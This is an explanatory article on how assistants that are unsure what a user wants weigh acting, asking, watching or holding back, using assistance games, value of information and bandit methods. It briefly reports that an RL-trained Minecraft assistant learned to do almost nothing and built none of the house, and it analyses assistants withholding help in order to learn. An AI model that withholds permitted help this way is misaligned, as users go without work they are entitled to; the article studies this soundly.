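# Helping now or learning first in agents that must discover what people want

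## What choice does a helper face when it does not know what someone wants?

An assistant, whether a robot or a piece of software, often has to find out what a person wants while it is already supposed to be helping. Decision theorists, roboticists and AI researchers treat this as a problem of acting under uncertainty, in which the assistant has only a rough idea of the goal it is meant to serve. A program that guesses which folder someone is about to open has this problem, and so does a chatbot given a vague request. Finding out more requires something from the user, if only a moment's attention, but acting without finding out may produce the wrong thing.

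Suppose an assistant cooks for a user who wants either dish A or dish B tonight. Based on past evenings, the assistant gives probability 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The right dish is worth 10 to the user, and the wrong dish or no dish is worth 0. These numbers measure what the assistant's help is worth, so an evening when the user cooks alone also counts as 0, however good the food is. The numbers have no unit, but every drawback is measured on the same scale, so a question that annoys the user a tenth as much as the right dinner pleases them counts as -1.

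The assistant has five options.

- It can act on its best guess and cook A. This takes none of the user's time, and on three evenings in ten it produces the wrong dinner.
- It can ask. A clarifying question before the cooking starts costs an interruption and perhaps a delay, and it works only if the user is around to answer and knows the answer.
- It can watch, noticing which cookbook lies open or what came home from the shop, while it gets on with whatever both dishes need. Watching is cheap. The evidence may be thin, though, and waiting for more of it makes dinner late.
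- It can start on A in plain view and await correction. If the user objects early, the cost is some wasted ingredients and the trouble of objecting. If nobody looks into the kitchen until eight o'clock, the cost is the dinner.
- It can hold back, leaving the user to cook alone, and see what they make. The user then goes without help for the whole evening.

An assistant can learn by watching behaviour that would have happened anyway, or by holding back help it could have given, because what people do unaided may reveal more about them. In the dinner case, holding back cannot improve the outcome that night, since serving nothing is worth exactly as little as serving the wrong dish. Any benefit has to come from later dinners.

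### Beliefs, policies and regret

The assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the different things the user might want, here 0.7 and 0.3. Bayes' rule turns an old belief into a new one. The assistant multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have done what this user just did, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, write the rule as

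$$P(g \mid O_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(g \mid O_{t-1})\, \pi(a \mid s, g),$$

where $g$ is a goal, $O_t$ is everything the assistant has observed up to time $t$, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that a user with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Z$ does the rescaling.

Suppose dish B has to begin with the rice, while dish A can begin equally well with the rice or the onions. The user puts the rice on. Someone who wants B does this with probability 1, and someone who wants A does it with probability 0.5. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for B and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for A. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of B is 0.46, up from 0.3, but A is still the best guess at 0.54.

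The accuracy of the update depends on $\pi$, the assumed model of how people with different goals behave. A common choice is the noisily rational user, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) also start from this model in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. This user takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action for the user's goal. At $\beta = 0$ the user acts at random. As $\beta$ grows, the user settles on the best actions and chooses evenly among ties, which explains the one half for the rice.

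A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation, given what it has seen so far. Reward is a number that scores how well things go for the user, and a good policy produces a high total reward over time. Many models give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The value of learning depends on the horizon, which is the number of future decisions in which the assistant can use what it learns. For a guest who leaves tomorrow, the horizon is one dinner, while for a flatmate it may be hundreds.

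A helper with a long horizon must trade off exploration and exploitation. Exploiting means taking the option that looks best given its current beliefs, while exploring means taking one that looks worse in order to learn from it. The simplest example is the bandit, a repeated choice among options whose average rewards the chooser can learn only by trying them. Assistance is a richer problem because the user can talk and because some actions explore and exploit at once. For example, a helper that cooks A where the user can see it is acting on its best guess and also, in effect, asking the user about it.

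Regret measures the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. An assistant that knew what the user wanted would earn 10 every evening, and one that always cooks A earns 7 on average, so it adds 3 of regret per evening until it learns. Fern and colleagues use this all-knowing benchmark. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses assistance regret, which compares what the user and assistant earned together with what the best fixed pair of policies, one for each, would have earned in hindsight. The assistant in that best pair still sees only the user's actions. A user who signals badly can therefore cause regret too.

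### The assistance game

An assistance game is a game in which user and assistant share one reward function that only the user knows at the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it by these parts:

- a set of states $S$ (how far dinner has got, what is left in the fridge);
- a set of actions for the user and another for the assistant, which need not be the same;
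- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the two have acted;
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, where the true one, $\theta$, encodes what the user wants (A or B);
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the same for both players, with $a^H$ for the user's action and $a^R$ for the assistant's;
- a starting distribution over states and parameters (the 0.7 and 0.3), and a discount factor.

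The value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of the shared reward,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step.

The parameter $\theta$ can describe far more than a choice between two dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming task, $\theta$ could be the set of tests the finished code should pass. In their experiments, $\theta$ is the house the user wants to build in the video game Minecraft, one of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses.

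The definition includes no separate reward for teaching or learning. But the assistant gains only when the user does, and the user gains when the assistant understands what they want, so the user has a reason to be clear and the assistant has a reason to pay attention.

### From a game to a POMDP

Solving the game means finding two policies that fit each other. If the designer instead fixes a model of the user in advance, with a probability for everything the user might do under each goal in each state, the user becomes part of the environment rather than a second player. At each step the assistant acts, the model produces a user response that depends on the hidden goal $\theta$, the state changes, and the assistant uses the response to update its belief about $\theta$. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of acting over time when part of the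 situation is hidden.

This step lets the assistant compare everything it might do by a single measure. Asking a question is one more action, which interrupts the user and has value only through the better actions that follow from the answer. Asking which of two identical brands of salt the user prefers would reduce the assistant's uncertainty but improve no dinner, so an optimal policy never asks it. The value of cooking A where the user can see it rises with the chance that A is right and with how much the user's reaction will reveal, and falls with the possible waste. Doing nothing is evaluated the same way. Fern and colleagues include it as a "noop", and in *More Than Irrational* (2025) an assistant for forgetful decision-makers chooses at each step between two kinds of hint and an action named DoNothing.

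The belief is also all the assistant needs to remember. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, even when the user is a full player, finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP for a single decision-maker. They also proved that some best pair depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, so the assistant in our example can forget the rice as long as it keeps its belief of 0.46.

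Fern and colleagues showed that finding the best policy for a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete, even when the environment is deterministic. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For the repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that in the long run secure at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computation is false.

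Working systems therefore approximate, which makes it harder to tell whether an idle assistant is holding back in order to learn. Fern and colleagues scored each action as if all doubt about the goal would vanish one step later, so the scores gave no value to learning by waiting. They tested this method in a simulated kitchen with eight recipes and twelve graduate students as cooks. One version of the assistant tended to wait until it strongly favoured one recipe, because no action looked good enough before then. It saved users about 54% of the actions they would have needed at best on their own, while a less cautious version saved about 64%. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of its early attempts to place or break blocks were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing and built 0% of the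 house.

Fixing the model of the user in advance also has a drawback, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call an inference ceiling. In the rice example, if the assistant interprets every move as that of someone working alone, a user who wants B cannot raise the assistant's belief in B above 0.46 with the opening move, however sensibly they choose it. In a block-building task with the same structure, an assistant that initially gives the true shape a probability below one third will finish the wrong shape whatever the user builds. An assistant that expects the user to take it into account can do better. It can reason that someone who wanted A would have reached for the onions because rice is ambiguous, so rice must mean B.

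That inference is only safe if the user was thinking about the assistant. If the user just happened to grab the rice, the assistant would confidently make the wrong dinner. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a bandit version in which the user's choices serve only as messages. The pair can learn at the fastest possible rate when both use the same code, and can do arbitrarily badly when they don't.

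### Where the formalism comes from

In a 2007 conference paper that shares its title with the later journal article, Fern and colleagues described an "assistant POMDP" in which the user's goal is the hidden state. By 2014 they called it a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Example goals include the dishes a person might want to cook and the folders they might want to reach. In the model, the user follows a fixed policy and is unaware of what the assistant believes.

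Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treated the user as a player in a game with the robot because they saw two faults in a simpler plan. Under that plan, the robot uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from the person's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is close to optimal, and then acts on the result. The first fault is easy to fix. A robot that adopted the reward function of someone making their morning coffee would want coffee itself, so it should aim to maximise the person's reward instead. The more serious fault is that a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot would ask what some of the buttons do and practise making coffee, even if the first cups were undrinkable.

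In one small example, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, so working alone they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that began with every preference equally likely would conclude from this that staples matter much more, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but a robot that takes this as a sign that the person values the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by choosing the items that best show the robot their preferences, even though those items are worth slightly less.

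A robot that learns a reward first and acts on it afterwards also can't ask anything once the learning phase is over, so it can't begin the part of a job it is sure of and settle the rest later. Laidlaw and colleagues see a related weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots, which teaches a model to produce responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this training discourages clarifying questions because raters score single responses. That looks right as a tendency, but it isn't inherent in the method, because raters who preferred a good question to a bad guess would train a model to ask.

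## When is an answer worth the wait?

To judge whether an assistant's question is a good one, a rater can use a measure from decision theory called the value of information, which is how much better the assistant can expect to do with the answer than without it. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, and Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, developed this measure for decision-makers who can learn something before they choose.

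### The formula

Write $b(\theta)$ for the assistant's belief that the user wants $\theta$, and $u(a,\theta)$ for what action $a$ is worth to a user who wants $\theta$. If the assistant decides now, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under $b$. If an answer $e$ arrives first, it updates its belief to $b_e$ and takes the best action for that belief. The value of information is the average gain from deciding later:

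$$\text{VoI} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_\theta b_e(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)\;-\;\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,u(a,\theta).$$

The formula leaves out the price of the answer. The assistant subtracts that afterwards, and asks only if something is left.

In the dinner example, an assistant that decides now cooks A, which earns 7 on average. With a perfect answer, it always cooks the right dish and earns 10, so the answer is worth 3. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act or Clarify?*, crediting Raiffa and Schlaifer, that the value of a perfect answer equals the expected regret of the best action available now. For cooking A, that regret is the same 3 per evening.

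Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the user shouts something from the shower, and the assistant hears the right dish 80% of the time, whichever dish that is. It hears "A" with probability 0.62, raising its belief in A to 0.90, and "B" with probability 0.38, raising its belief in B to 0.63. Either way, the assistant should cook the dish it heard, which earns 8 on average, so the answer is worth 1.

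At 70% accuracy the answer is worth nothing. Hearing "B" now moves the belief to exactly 0.5, where A is still as good a choice as B, so the assistant could cook A whatever it heard. In general, an answer with accuracy $q$ is worth $10q - 7$ when $q$ is above 0.7 and zero when $q$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. As Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, this flat stretch exists because, with finitely many actions, each one stays best over a range of beliefs. Evidence that only moves the belief within that range can't improve the choice.

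People roughly follow the formula. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if the drinks list was long. If it was short, they tended to read out the whole list, which takes little effort and covers what the customer wants without a question. People followed the formula less closely in a second experiment, where they rated how likely they were to ask before obeying requests like "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Going from one possible reading of the request to two raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. Adding a third reading had no measurable further effect, although it lowers the chance of guessing right from a half to a third. Giving mistakes worse consequences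 raised the rating by only about 4 points.

### Why free information cannot hurt

For a single rational decision-maker, the value of information is never negative. The dinner example can be drawn as a graph, with the belief in A, $b$, on the horizontal axis from 0 to 1 and expected reward on the vertical axis. Cooking A earns $10b$, a rising line, and cooking B earns $10(1-b)$, a falling line. The assistant cooks whichever dish has the higher expected reward, so its expected reward forms a V whose lowest point is 5, at $b = 0.5$.

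An answer can lead to several possible later beliefs, but their average, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the current belief. For the 80% answer, the belief in A becomes 0.90 with probability 0.62 and 0.37 with probability 0.38, which averages to 0.7. The average reward after the answer lies on a straight line between two points on the V-shaped graph of reward against belief. That line never passes below the V, so the average reward is at least the reward for deciding now.

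With more dishes and more possible tastes, the argument is the same. The expected reward of each fixed action is linear in the belief, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Writing $V(b)$ for that maximum, Jensen's inequality for convex functions gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V(b_e)] \;\ge\; V(\mathbb{E}[b_e]) \;=\; V(b).$$

An assistant that has heard the answer can still do what it had planned. It gains from asking only if some possible answer would make another action strictly better.

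Philosophers usually credit this result to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, Hosiasson's 1931 paper, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that the proof needs more than free information. Finding out must not change the thing in question. His counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. The decision-maker must also expect to update correctly and then act on the result. The theorem assumes a standard form of expected-utility theory. It fails in evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the world and can lead a reasoner to refuse a free look inside a box. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows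 that the theorem also fails for decision-makers with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. More information can seem to hurt when two agents react to each other.

The theorem assumes that asking a question changes nothing, and for an assistant this is the condition most likely to fail. A user who has been asked five questions about dinner may no longer want it. The assistant can subtract some of this harm from the value of asking, but the theorem doesn't cover questions that change what the user wants.

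### Information that changes no decision

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(b) = -\sum_\theta b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$, in bits, and the information gain of a question is $H(b) - \sum_e P(e)H(b_e)$. The assistant's uncertainty about the dish starts at 0.88 bits. The table lists the two measures for five things the assistant might learn before tonight's dinner.

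| What the assistant learns | Information gain (bits) | Value tonight |
|---|---|---|
| The dish, from a perfect answer | 0.88 | 3 |
| The dish, from an answer that is right 80% of the time | 0.24 | 1 |
| The dish, from an answer that is right 70% of the time | 0.10 | 0 |
| Whether curry paste is on the counter (users who want B leave it out one evening in ten, users who want A never do) | 0.05 | 0.3 |
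| Which of four equally likely plate colours the user likes best, when every plate in the house is white | 2.00 | 0 |

An assistant that ranked questions by information gain would ask about the plates first. It would also prefer the 70% answer to a look at the counter, although only the look can improve dinner. The curry paste is seldom there, but when it is, the assistant switches to B and is certain to be right. Whitmeyer proves more generally that even a small amount of information has some value if it comes in the form that best suits the decision, but small amounts in the least useful form are worth nothing at almost every starting belief.

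*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that applies the value-of-information formula to language models. The paper shows that the value of a question equals its information gain if asking carries no penalty and the reward for getting the task right is replaced by the logarithm of the assistant's belief in the user's true intent. An assistant that maximises information gain therefore behaves as if the user wanted only for it to be sure of their intent.

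Robots that learn people's preferences can waste questions in the same way. A robot that learns a reward function from a person's choices between examples may try to pin down every parameter, even when many different parameter values would lead it to behave the same way. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) treat two reward functions as equivalent if, for example, they rank all behaviours in the same order. They then choose questions that distinguish only between functions that are not equivalent. Their method outperformed choosing questions by ordinary information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive-robot task and a language task. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another example, in which a learner measures precisely how bad certain situations are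 when it already knows to avoid them.

That paper also says that information gain is the right measure when the researcher wants to know the reward function itself, as in studies of animal behaviour. The choice is less clear for an assistant that doesn't yet know what decisions it will face. If it may shop for plates next month, knowing the favourite colour does have some value. The value-of-information formula counts this only if the designer included the shopping trip in the model. Information gain includes the colour because it counts information whether or not it is useful, so it also includes a great deal that will never matter.

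### Holding back over several dinners

Now suppose the assistant cooks for $n$ evenings for a user whose taste doesn't change. If it holds back on the first evening, it earns 0, sees which dish the user makes, and cooks the right one from then on. The table compares the total for this option with the totals for the others. In the third row, the assistant learns only from the user's reaction on the first evening. In the last row, $c$ is the user's loss from being asked the question.

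| First evening | Total over $n$ evenings | $n=3$ | $n=6$ | $n=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook A and learn nothing, then or later | $7n$ | 21 | 42 | 210 |
| Hold back | $10(n-1)$ | 20 | 50 | 290 |
| Cook A; the reaction reveals the taste half the time | $7+8.5(n-1)$ | 24 | 49.5 | 253.5 |
| Cook A; the reaction always reveals the taste | $7+10(n-1)$ | 27 | 57 | 297 |
| Ask, get a perfect answer, cook the right dish | $10n-c$ | $30-c$ | $60-c$ | $300-c$ |

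Holding back scores higher than blind guessing from 4 evenings on, starting at 30 to 28. But blind guessing is a weak baseline, because it assumes the assistant learns nothing from watching someone eat the wrong dinner. If the user's face reveals their taste as well as their own cooking would, serving A beats holding back by 7 at every horizon, because the assistant learns the same thing and some users get help in the meantime.

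If the reaction reveals the taste only half the time, and the first evening is the only chance to learn, holding back wins from 6 evenings on, when it scores 50 against 49.5. This result depends heavily on there being only one chance. If each evening's reaction instead has a one-half chance of revealing the taste, the assistant cooks in ignorance for fewer than two evenings on average. Each of those evenings has an expected loss of 3, so the total expected loss stays below 6. Holding back loses 10 on the first evening and never catches up. By the same calculation, holding back doesn't win at any horizon if each reaction reveals the taste with probability 0.3 or more. With a probability of 0.1, it wins from 4 evenings on, the same threshold as against blind guessing.

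These figures are too favorable to holding back in one respect, because they assume that the user's own cooking reveals their taste perfectly. People who cook alone often make what is easy. If the dish they make is the one they would want from the assistant only 80% of the time, holding back earns $8(n-1)$ and needs 9 evenings to beat a blind guess, and at 70% it never beats one.

Asking is even harder to beat. A question with a perfect answer earns $10n - c$, where $c$ is the annoyance of being asked. Holding back earns $10n - 10$, the same as asking with $c = 10$. Asking therefore wins whenever $c$ is below 10, and few questions annoy people as much as the right dinner pleases them. But people can't always say what they like. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, $c$ is 1, and reactions reveal nothing, asking earns $8n - 1$ and holding back overtakes it at 5 evenings.

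The general conditions follow from the same arithmetic. Let $v_H$, $v_A$ and $v_Q$ be the average reward on each later evening after the assistant has held back, acted or asked. Holding back is the best of the three only if

$$(n-1)(v_H - v_A) > 7 \quad\text{and}\quad (n-1)(v_H - v_Q) > v_Q - c,$$

where 7 is what the best guess earns tonight and $v_Q - c$ is what asking earns tonight. So the user's unaided behaviour has to reveal something that improves later help and that neither their reactions nor their answers would reveal nearly as well. The assistant also needs enough later evenings to earn back the help it withheld. A user who won't be around for long, or who talks freely about food, rules holding back out.

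Sometimes it is right to leave the user alone even when there is nothing to learn by waiting. The wrong dish might be worth -30 instead of 0 if, say, the user wants B on days when A would make them ill. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) shows that acting is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds $C/(C+B)$, where $B$ is the benefit of acting rightly and $C$ is the loss from acting wrongly. Here that threshold is 30/40, or 0.75, and the assistant's probability of being right is only 0.7. Doing nothing is therefore better than guessing even if tonight is the only night, and anything the assistant learns from watching is an added benefit. Asking is better than doing nothing if it lowers the payoff by less than 10.

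### Delay, and acts that can't be undone

So far, the penalty for asking has not depended on when the answer arrives. If the user is out and every ten minutes of delay lowers the value of their meal by 1, whatever they eat, a perfect answer is worth waiting up to half an hour for, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth waiting up to ten minutes for.

Delay can also reduce what the answer is worth, because an assistant that keeps working on its best guess has less and less left to change. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as

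$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,(1 - C(t)),$$

where $C(t)$ is the share of the work that depends on the missing information and that nobody can undo. They define $C(t)$ as a share of the actions taken so far, but it has to be a share of the whole job, or a single misguided first step would make every later answer worthless.

Researchers tested how delay affects the value of an answer by giving four AI models from late 2025 84 tasks with part of the instructions missing and no way to ask for it. They supplied the missing part after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions the job should take, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In one benchmark of short jobs with software tools, models solved 80% of the tasks when they knew the goal from the start and 40% when they never learned it. They solved 78% when they learned the goal after 10% of the expected actions,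 and 50% when they learned it after 30%. After 70%, learning the goal no longer helped. Details about which data to use lost their value more slowly.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the halfway point does worse than none, but their own code-repair results don't support this. Models that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71% of those tasks, compared with 46% for models that never learned it. This may be partly because code is easy to rewrite, and partly because some of these repairs took a single action, so all five clarification timings fell at the same moment.

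Discounting particularly weakens the case for holding back, which gives up reward today for rewards later. A discount factor of 0.9 could represent a 10% chance each evening that the user moves out before the next dinner. Holding back then still does better than blind guessing over 4 or more evenings. It needs at least 5 evenings at 0.8 and 7 at 0.75, and at 0.7 or below it never does better, however long the horizon. Compared with a single reaction that reveals the taste half the time, holding back needs 8 evenings at a discount factor of 0.9, up from 6 without discounting, and at 0.8 it never does better.

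Acts that can't be undone, by contrast, favour waiting. Suppose dishes A and B both need the only fish in the house, and the user will be home in an hour to say which dish they want. The right dish is worth 10 on time and 9 an hour late. Starting A now uses up the fish and has an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the assistant should wait and earn 9. But if it could switch to B when the user came home and still make a dinner worth 8, starting A now would have an expected reward of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so it should start.

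Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this effect in decisions about developing wild land. A planner who compares building now with the expected benefits of leaving the land alone, both on today's estimates, will build too readily, because leaving the land alone also keeps open the choice to build later, when the estimates are better. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value. In the fish example, an assistant that ignored that it was about to learn something would expect to cook A in an hour anyway, which is worth 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, so it would start now, which is worth 7. Waiting is actually worth 9, and the difference of 2.7 between 9 and 6.3 is the option value.

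Waiting can also be irreversible, for example if the fishmonger shuts at six. But an assistant that leaves the fish alone for an hour can still put the rice on, so nobody has to cook alone. Waiting this way differs from holding back in the dinner table example above.

### Clues that pay off only together

Computing the full value of a question means considering every sequence of questions that might follow it, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Designers therefore tend to use a one-step estimate, which assumes that the assistant will act right after the next answer. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) states that, under this assumption, a measurement helps only if it changes which option looks best.

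Two independent clues about dinner, each right 70% of the time, can be worth getting together even though each is worth nothing alone. A one-step assistant won't give up any reward for either. But 42% of the time the first clue points to B and leaves the belief at 0.5. A second clue then raises the expected reward from 5 to 7, so it is worth 2, and the two clues together are worth 0.42 × 2 = 0.84. If each clue reduces the reward by 0.2, and the assistant gets the second only when the first points to B, the expected reduction is about 0.28, so the plan is clearly worthwhile. For a user who stays for 30 dinners, the same two clues are worth about 25.

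*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows why this is hard to repair. Many measures of uncertainty have diminishing returns, meaning that each new observation adds less than the one before. Repeatedly adding the best single observation then achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. The value of information lacks this property because it may take several observations to change a decision, so the same method has no such guarantee. Even computing the value exactly is intractable in quite simple models. These difficulties are a fair practical argument for using information gain, which has diminishing returns when the observations are independent given the user's goal.

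One partial remedy is for the assistant to treat a fixed batch of observations as one step, which would be enough to find the pair of dinner clues. Heckerman and colleagues proposed ranking the tests by their individual value and then checking the best two together, the best three, and so on. To avoid going through every combination of results, they add up the weight of evidence from each test and approximate the total by a bell curve. The method can still miss a good combination of low-ranked tests. It is unclear how much the one-step rule matters in practice, though they cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which it did little harm to a program that diagnosed congenital heart disease.

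When acting ends the matter, the one-step estimate of a question's value may be too low but never too high, because it leaves out the option to ask more questions later, which can only add value. So if the estimate favours a question, asking is better than acting at once. This no longer holds when the assistant can also learn from acting, because the estimate can then be too high. Over 30 dinners, an assistant that ignores what it could learn from the user's reactions expects a total of 210 from cooking A and 300 from knowing the user's taste, so it would ask about the taste even if asking reduced the user's total by up to 90. If the first reaction would have revealed the taste anyway, the question was worth only 3, the expected gain on the first dinner.

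## How do bandit methods balance learning tastes against serving them?

An assistant that learns only from reactions has to serve something every evening, and it learns nothing about the dish it didn't serve. Bandit methods are rules for choosing under that condition. To turn the dinner example into a bandit, suppose the user's appetite varies, so that they enjoy dish A on a certain fraction of evenings and dish B on a different fraction. The assistant knows neither fraction and can't ask. Each dinner now counts as 1 if the user enjoys it and 0 otherwise.

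A greedy rule always serves the dish with the highest expected success rate, given the record so far. This policy is myopic and can get stuck on a worse dish. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the greedy rule starts with the worst option and that option succeeds twice, its estimate settles near 0.7 while the estimates for the other two stay at their starting value of 0.5, so the rule never tries them.

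A common fix is to pick an option at random a small share of the time. This eventually finds the best option, but it wastes trials. Suppose one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, a second 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. The second is almost certainly worse than the first, yet random exploration tries it as often as the third, the only one whose success rate is still very uncertain.

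### Optimism, or a weighted draw

Upper-confidence-bound rules, or UCB for short, score each option by the highest success rate that its record makes plausible, and pick the highest score. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give a version for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}_i = \hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{2 n_i}},$$

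where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward from option $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the assistant has tried it, $t$ is the number of the current round, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of optimism. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the assistant serves the dish and creeps up while the dish goes unserved.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, leaves the choice partly to chance. For each dish, the assistant starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, its belief about a dish's rate is a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$, whose mean is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. Each evening it draws one rate at random from each dish's distribution and serves the dish with the higher draw. It therefore serves each dish with probability equal to the chance, under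 its current beliefs, that the dish is the better one.

The table applies both rules to one history. On the first two evenings the assistant serves each dish once, and the user enjoys A but not B. After that, the assistant chooses dishes using UCB with $\alpha = 4$. The last column gives the chance that Thompson sampling would have served B given the same record.

| Evening | Successes with A | Successes with B | UCB score, A | UCB score, B | UCB serves | Thompson's chance of B |
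|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2.48 | 1.48 | A (enjoyed) | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2.18 | 1.67 | A (not enjoyed) | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1.70 | 1.79 | B (enjoyed) | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1.76 | 1.84 | B | 0.37 |

The scores exceed 1, the highest possible success rate, because the bonus is very large when there is so little data. On evening 5, UCB serves a dish that failed the only time it was tried, since one failure is weak evidence. The greedy rule would have served A on all four evenings. In the three-option case above, Thompson sampling picks the first option with probability 0.82, the barely tried third with probability 0.18, and the second almost never.

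### What an arm is worth over the evenings that remain

Neither of these rules takes into account how much time is left to use what it learns. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) notes that neither Thompson sampling nor the UCB family comes from dynamic programming, the standard way to optimise a sequence of decisions. On evening 6, UCB serves B even to a guest who leaves the next morning, although A is the better choice for that guest.

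The Gittins index takes the future into account. It compares each dish with a takeaway that pleases the user at a known, fixed rate. A dish's index is the takeaway rate that would leave the assistant indifferent between ordering the takeaway for good and cooking the dish at least once more, with the option to switch to the takeaway later. The assistant computes each dish's index separately and serves the dish with the highest one.

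With a discount factor of 0.9, a dish the assistant has never tried has an index of about 0.70, although its expected success rate is only 0.5. The difference is the value of learning about the dish. After one success and one failure, the expected rate is still 0.5, but the index falls to 0.63 because the assistant has less left to learn. So on evening 6, when B's index is 0.63 and A's is 0.71, an assistant following the Gittins rule serves A. It would also have served A on the previous three evenings. A discount factor closer to 1 raises the index of untried dishes, and with a factor of 0 the index equals the expected success rate.

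For independent arms and a constant discount factor, no policy has a higher expected total reward than the Gittins index policy. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, call the exact theorem "rather fragile", and its conditions usually won't hold for an assistant. If the user dislikes the fish curry, the fish pie looks worse too, so the dishes are not independent. The theorem also requires that nothing about a dish changes while the assistant isn't serving it, and this condition fails when the user is still finding out what they like.

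### Paying for information

When one dish can teach the assistant about another, it may help to measure the teaching directly. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, choose among options, or random mixtures of options, by minimising

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret this round})^2}{\text{information gain about which option is best}}.$$

Suppose the assistant knows that the user enjoys dish A on half of all evenings. Dish B is new. With probability 0.2 the user would enjoy it 75% of the time, and otherwise only 25% of the time. If the assistant serves A, its expected regret is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and it learns nothing. If it serves B, its expected regret is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 and it gains about 0.12 bits of information about the user's taste. If it serves B with probability $q$, the ratio of squared expected regret to information gained is $(0.05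 + 0.15q)^2 / (0.12q)$. This is smallest at $q = 1/3$, so the assistant serves B with probability 1/3, while Thompson sampling would serve it with probability 1/5.

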